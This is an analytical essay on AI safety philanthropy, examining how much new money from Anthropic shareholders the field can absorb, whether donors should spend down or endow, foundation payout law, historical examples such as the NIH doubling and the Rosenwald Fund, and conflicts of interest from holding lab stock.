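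At Anthropic's listing price, the middle estimate of the coming wave would raise AI safety funding by about $3.6 billion a year, from $1.8 billion to about $5.4 billion. The higher estimates go well past $10 billion. The next table shows the first year the field would spend at least $10 billion if it kept growing at a steady rate, starting from either what funders expect to commit in 2026 or the lower guess at what charities will actually spend.

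| Yearly growth | Starting from $1.8 billion | Starting from $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2033 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2031 | 2032 |
| 100% | 2029 | 2030 |

At 50% annual growth, the field needs 4.2 years from the higher starting point and 5.7 from the lower one. Doubling every year shortens these times to 2.5 and 3.3 years. Even 2.5 years is too long for someone who shares the AI Futures Project's timelines.

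Even if spending doubles each year from $1.8 billion, the field will absorb only $10.8 billion in 2027 and 2028 combined, less than a single Anthropic co-founder's pledge of about $13 billion. A co-founder probably couldn't spend that whole pledge well on AI safety by the end of 2028, even if every other donor stopped giving. Most ordinary employees don't face this limit, because a $5 million gift is a small part of what the field already spends.

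Coefficient's own giving has grown faster than the table assumes. It doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. But grants can grow faster than the work they pay for. If the field spent half of its $10 billion on computing and the rest on staff at $500,000 each, it would need 10,000 people. Starting from 1,700 people in 2025 and growing 30% a year, it would reach that number in 2032, or in 2034 if it started from 1,100.

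The field may not need to get that big. In a discussion of the 2025 headcount from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, its author compared AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine effort, which had about 2,000. The author got these rough figures from ChatGPT. At $500,000 each, 3,000 people would cost $1.5 billion a year, which is less than funders expect to give in 2026. Another participant replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. Both can be right, since the field may need more people quickly but have little use for $10 billion.

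### Building capacity before the wave

Someone who plans to give later can make those later gifts more useful by helping the field grow now. The simple crowding formula, V = 1/G^η, assumes that total spending grows by a factor of G while the supply of good projects stays the same. If the supply also grows, by a factor of C, the formula becomes:

V = (C / G)^η

In the middle estimate of the wave, spending grows from $1.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so G is 3. If the supply of good projects doubles, V rises from 0.33 to 0.67 when η is 1, and from 0.58 to 0.82 when η is 0.5.

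Even a small change in C can be worth a lot to a large donor. Suppose a donor has $1 billion saved for later and can spend $10 million now on new grantmakers, managers and organizations. If this increases the later supply of good projects by 5%, then at η = 1 it is worth as much as adding $50 million to the savings. The same improvement is worth only $50,000 to a donor who has saved $1 million, but the improvement also helps every other AI safety donor. Donors who care about the result, and not about whose money achieved it, should count all of that benefit.

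MATS shows what such a grant can do. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, which started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Donors remember the successes, but most $250,000 grants produce nothing like it. MATS also took years to grow, so a donor couldn't have created today's program in 2026 by offering a hundred times as much.

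Coefficient Giving cites the same reason for speeding up. It expects more philanthropic money, though it doesn't know how much or when. It thinks money received today is worth more than money received in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. This favors early capacity grants, but it doesn't mean a donor should give everything early. If the early grants work, V rises and holding the rest becomes more attractive. If other donors never arrive, the new organizations may run short of money, as FTX's grantees did.

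### When money grows faster than people

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most of the country's academic medical research. Congress doubled its budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, and then nearly stopped increasing it. The NIH funded about 30% of applications for research projects during the doubling, but only 20% by 2006. Universities had built laboratories and hired researchers while the budget was growing, and those researchers kept applying after the growth ended.

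The NIH budget grew by only 15% a year during that boom, yet many young scientists still ended up competing for too few grants. AI safety funding has just grown more than threefold in a year. But the worst problems at the NIH came when growth stopped, and donors can plan for that better than Congress does. Grants that last three years and shrink gradually give a group time to adjust. A donor who expects transformative AI by 2028 may also accept the risk of a funding slump in 2031, though the people who would lose their jobs might not accept it.

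Extra money can also raise pay without producing much more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that when the US government spent more on research, a significant part went into higher wages for scientists who would have worked in the field anyway. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30–50% too high. Higher pay could do more good in AI safety, because many of the people a charity wants to hire have offers from companies that are trying to make AI more capable. But some of them already do safety research at a lab, and doubling their salary to hire them away may add little research for the money.

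MacKenzie Scott's giving is a more encouraging example. She had given away more than $26 billion by the end of 2025, mostly in large, unrestricted gifts. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveyed recipients over three years, found that most reported stronger finances and few had run into the sudden shortage that critics predicted. The surveys are evidence against Carol N's use of Scott as a cautionary example, but they aren't conclusive. Charities have little reason to criticize a donor who might give again, and stronger finances don't show that the money did good. Most of Scott's recipients were also established organizations, which can handle a sudden budget increase more easily than a ten-person safety lab can.

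Weak projects are most likely to get money where few people check them. Based on the figures in the funder list, Coefficient has one AI safety staff member for every $14 million it expects to give in 2026, Longview has one for every $27 million, and the OpenAI Foundation has one for every $125 million. The foundation can do well by making large grants to groups that others have already examined, but then it adds little independent judgement. A new donor faces the same choice. Copying Coefficient is quick and usually safe, but it makes the field depend even more on the views of one organization, which already accounts for more than half of expected funding.

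Money from lab shares could also make the groups it funds less independent. Transformer reports concerns that charities funded by Anthropic employees will avoid criticizing the company, or will look like its lobbyists even if they do criticize it. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, warned about the risks of paying people to hold you accountable. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI labs, while METR refuses it. If Anthropic staff fund alignment research and training, donors with no lab shares can reduce the problem by moving their money to the evaluators and critics who need to stay independent.

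## Should the money be spent to zero or kept as an endowment?

An Anthropic co-founder who can't spend $13 billion well by the end of 2028 has to decide what to do with the rest. They can spend down, giving everything away by a chosen date and closing the fund, or they can endow, keeping the capital invested and giving away part of it each year with no end date.

### The legal minimum

Many rich American families keep their charitable money in a private foundation, a charity that usually gets its money from one source and makes grants to others. A private foundation must spend roughly 5% of its endowment's value on charitable work each year. According to the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, the rule is meant to stop foundations from collecting and investing gifts without ever spending anything.

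A foundation has until the end of the following year to make each year's required payments, and it owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. A foundation that opens in January 2027 could therefore put off its first required grants until December 2028.

Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who took part in the Asterisk discussion, said the industry reports an average payout of 15–20% a year. But it doesn't publish figures for each account, and some donors empty theirs within a few years while others leave the money there for life.

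The 5% rule is little help in deciding when to give shares that are growing fast. If a fund pays out 5% at the start of a year and the rest grows by 30%, the fund ends the year 23.5% larger. After ten such years it has more than eight times its starting value. It would have to pay out 23% a year to stay the same size.

A fund that pays out 5% of its shares each year still holds 86% of them after three years, whatever the share price, and takes more than 13 years to part with half. A donor who expects transformative AI in 2029 and pays only the 5% minimum will still have most of the money when it arrives.

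The law also lets a foundation give quickly and then stop for a while, because spending above the minimum counts toward the minimum for the next five years. Suppose a $100 million foundation gives away $25 million in its first year, $20 million more than it has to. If the remaining $75 million keeps its value, the minimum is $3.75 million a year, and the extra $20 million covers all five years. If the foundation's shares triple in value, the minimum triples too, and the extra $20 million covers less than two years.

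### Funds that close and funds that last

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune running the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought that permanent funds become bureaucratic and that later generations could deal with their own problems. He told the trustees of his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline. Rosenwald's money helped build nearly 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South. The economists Daniel Aaronson and Bhashkar Mazumder found in 2011 that these schools raised attendance, literacy and years of schooling.

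Rosenwald's fund also shows the risk of a charity depending on one company. It held mostly Sears stock, which fell by about 90% after 1929, and other foundations had to help it pay the grants it had promised.

Chuck Feeney, a co-founder of Duty Free Shoppers, gave away about $8 billion through the Atlantic Philanthropies. Its board decided in 2002 to spend everything and made the last grants in 2016, so the charities it supported had many years to prepare. The Gates Foundation announced in May 2025 that it would close at the end of 2045 and spend about $200 billion before then, twice as much as in its first 25 years. It had planned to continue for 20 years after its founders' deaths.

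Permanent foundations can take up problems that their founders didn't foresee. The Rockefeller Foundation opened in 1913 and thirty years later began the crop research in Mexico that led to the Green Revolution. If it had closed after 25 years, it would have missed what may be its most valuable work.

In *Give Later*, Vivalt makes an economist's case for a fund that invests first and gives later. People care too little about the future, so investments return about 7% a year while the economy grows by only 3–4%, and a patient donor can profit from the gap. Knowledge about how to do good is also improving. Vivalt also doubts that today is the best time to give in the foreseeable future, since people throughout history have thought they lived at a special time.

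These arguments are weaker for AI safety. A gap of three or four percentage points is small compared with a 20% yearly chance that money becomes useless. Donors with short timelines can also point to specific evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, even though people have often been wrong about living at a turning point.

There is little evidence on whether funds do more good by spending everything or by lasting indefinitely. Donors choose a fund's lifespan along with its causes and staff, so comparing the Rosenwald Fund, which closed, with the Rockefeller Foundation, which still exists, mostly compares the donors. Old foundations also get credit for their best work, while few people study the decades in which they did nothing remarkable.

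An endowment can last a long time. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young tradesmen, with instructions to spend part of the money after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. The two funds had nearly the same terms, so much of the difference presumably came from how later managers ran them.

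### Three ways to release the money

Donors who expect transformative AI in about five years have a reason to spend their whole fund by then. Reich adds that if AI brings abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need donations afterwards, so donors who believe this should spend much more each year. But donors also have reasons to keep a reserve, since they could be wrong about the date, and MacAskill may be right that some of the best chances to help will come while AI is already transforming the world.

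The table compares three designs, ignoring investment returns. A fund with a closing date gives 20% of its starting money each year for five years. A fund that pays a yearly share gives 20% of what it has left each year, the rate the one-fund rule gives if δ is 20% and η is 1. A fund with a reserve gives 12% of its starting money each year for five years and keeps the other 40% until an agreed event, such as AI passing a capability threshold. Suppose this event comes a year before transformative AI, and the fund then manages to spend half of the reserve. That half is 20% of its starting money, the same fraction that Cook and Corlouer's funder spends after a year's warning.

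| Money spent before transformative AI | AI arrives after 2 years | After 5 years | After 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing date | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Yearly share | 36% | 67% | 96% |
| Reserve, fund notices the event | 44% | 80% | 80% |
| Reserve, fund misses the event | 24% | 60% | 60% |

The fund with a closing date works best if AI arrives roughly when the donor expects. If AI takes fifteen years, that fund has nothing to give for the last ten, while the fund that pays a yearly share spends 29% of its money in that time. The fund with a reserve does worst in every column if it misses the event, so the choice of event matters a lot.

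A reserve makes more sense if it is held for an event that will make grants unusually useful. Suppose a donor sees a 30% chance that a major AI law comes up for a vote within two years, and thinks a dollar spent on the debate then would do four times as much good as a dollar given today. A reserved dollar would do an expected 1.2 times as much good as a dollar given today (0.3 × 4), even if it does no good when there is no vote. If the chance is only 20%, the expected good from spending on the vote falls to 0.8 times that of giving today, and the donor should hold the dollar back only if it would still do at least a quarter as much good as a dollar given today when there is no vote. A small reserve is easier to justify than a large one, because the first dollars spent on the vote will do the most good.

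Trustees also need to recognize the event when it happens. A rule that releases money "when AI becomes dangerous" would leave them arguing about whether the condition had been met when they should be making grants. A better rule would specify a test, name someone outside the labs to judge whether a model has passed it, and set a date when the money goes out even if none has. The trustees could agree on conditional grants in advance, so that charities have plans ready. They should also keep the reserve out of lab stock, since the political opening might follow an accident that makes AI shares crash.

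Vivalt suggests a fund that pays out faster as the risk of disaster or of a change in its values rises, and pays out everything at once in the extreme case. She also describes a simpler fund in which software automatically pays out 5% a year and the rest in year ten. If it starts with $1 million and earns 7% a year, it pays out about $480,000 over the first nine years and $1.16 million in the tenth. Her example is cash for people in developing countries, who will probably still need it in ten years. If transformative AI made the money useless after three years, the fund would have paid out only about $150,000 by then.

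### What can go wrong while the money waits

Many donors who wait may never give. Dickens estimated that 10% of individual donors stop wanting to give each year. At that rate, 73% would still want to give after three years and 35% after ten. His estimate for long-lived institutions is 0.5% a year, which would leave 95% still wanting to give after ten years.

Donor-advised funds can also make it easier to put off giving. Reich points out that the sponsor earns fees on the assets, so it has a reason to keep them invested. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving is less worried, because the average payout from these funds is much higher than a foundation's 5%.

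Even committed donors can wait too long. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna, who co-founded Coefficient Giving with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, regretted that they were slow to respond to lead poisoning. They identified it as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but held back, partly to wait for more research, while lead continued to harm children.

Institutions change their values too. When Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, he complained that its staff didn't appreciate the capitalism that had paid for their work, but he couldn't take the money back.

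Holding lab stock can also distort a donor's judgement about the lab. Suppose someone with $20 million in Anthropic shares is considering a $100,000 grant to campaign for a law that would lower the company's value by 5%. If the campaign succeeds, their shares would lose $1 million in value. They may sincerely conclude that the law is a bad idea, and it would be hard for anyone, including the donor, to tell whether the shares had influenced them.

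Moving the shares into a charitable account removes most of the personal gain, and Moskovitz and Tuna have donated their Anthropic stake. But the charitable budget still depends on the lab's success. Lab staff can argue that they make better grants because they know the company much better than outsiders do. That is a good reason to ask for their advice, but someone without shares could still make the final decision on grants that might hurt the company.

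Mowshowitz objects that investing in AI may speed up the race. This objection is weaker against someone who keeps shares they already own, because they give the lab no new money and any help is indirect. Suppose selling $10 million of stock would lower the company's market value by $10 million, and the company later sells new shares worth 5% of its total value. The company would then raise $500,000 less than if the holder had kept the stock. On these rough numbers, keeping the shares helps the lab much less than a $10 million grant could help safety work.

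Early investors gave the lab money, though they can argue that the lab would have found other backers. Their public support may matter more than their cash. If well-known safety funders own part of a lab, job applicants may take this as approval, and the funders may find it awkward to criticize the lab later.

### Ways to bind a fund

In the Forethought conversation, MacAskill and Davidson discuss protecting a fund from changes in the donor's values by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation whose constitution limits what it can do. This is a much stronger safeguard than a donor-advised fund, which guarantees that the money goes to charity but not that it goes to AI safety or is granted in time.

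The constitution has to allow for success as well as failure. Franklin Roosevelt founded what became the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. After vaccines brought the disease under control, the charity turned to birth defects. An AI safety foundation could face a similar choice if researchers solve the main technical problems, and its founder should say in advance whether it should then close or take up something else. But a strict constitution also prevents good changes of mind, such as a decision to fund political work instead of research.

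Independence from the lab also matters, because directors who serve on both boards may hesitate to sell shares if a large sale would lower the company's share price. When health insurers in California converted from nonprofits to companies in the 1990s, the deals created foundations with separate boards. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring worries that its foundation shares leaders with the company and depends on it financially.

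An ordinary employee can get some of this protection without a foundation. They can move the shares they've set aside for safety grants into a donor-advised fund, arrange in advance for it to sell a fixed number on set dates, and tell a few friends how much they plan to grant each year. Reich suggests that anyone who uses such a fund commit to granting 10–20% a year. A donor who expects transformative AI within five years would need to grant the money faster than that.

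### What the largest holders have said

The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares at the end of 2025. Its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. He wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that this included early steps toward a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. The 5% rule would require spending of about $8.4 billion a year, but the rule doesn't apply because the foundation is legally a public charity. Berger suspects the foundation will eventually become a private one. It has since said it wants to move with "the urgency of a startup", and was hiring for more than 20 roles because its team was still small.

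Davidmanheim (2026) argues in *$1 billion is not enough* that the OpenAI Foundation should plan to spend everything within a decade. If OpenAI keeps growing, the foundation can afford to give tens of billions of dollars a year. If AI transforms the world, later grants will matter less. If the company falters, the foundation should have sold while the price was high. He also argues that the foundation could sell and still keep its power to appoint the company's board, because that power comes from a special class of shares.

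One reader replied that many charities would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. Davidmanheim answered that even with hundredfold growth, giving away $20 billion a year would reduce the foundation's eventual wealth by only about 13%. The exact figure is 11% if it gives at the end of each year and 25% if it gives at the start, which means giving up $1.7–3.7 trillion later in exchange for $120 billion of grants. Giving early then does more good only if later dollars do less than about 3–7% as much good as early ones. If total spending also rises a hundredfold, V is 1% when returns diminish quickly (η = 1), which supports Davidmanheim's case for giving early, and 10% when they diminish more slowly (η = 0.5), which supports waiting.

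Another reader objected that a new foundation can't responsibly spend billions in its first years, and proposed a public target of 5% of assets by 2028. Davidmanheim thought this was far too slow for an organization whose company expects AGI soon, and pointed out that the foundation could give through established funders while it hires.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, is spending faster. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the couple were approaching "a spend-down rate", and Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that they aim to give as much as they can as quickly as they can. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the couple, is on track to give away $2 billion this year. Other donors provide part of that money,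 so the couple's share would be at most about 10% of their roughly $20 billion fortune.

Reich says that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these. The Gates Foundation, for example, meant to stay small but now employs one or two thousand people. Good Ventures may be able to do all three. It has no staff of its own because Coefficient Giving, which employs about 180 people, finds and recommends the grants. Anthropic donors could use the same arrangement.

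Anthropic's co-founders have said how much they intend to give, but their pledges leave the timing, amounts and recipients open, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The dollar value of the pledge also changes quickly. On 26 October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. At the listing price three weeks later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. The increase of about $32 billion is nearly 18 times what funders expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026.
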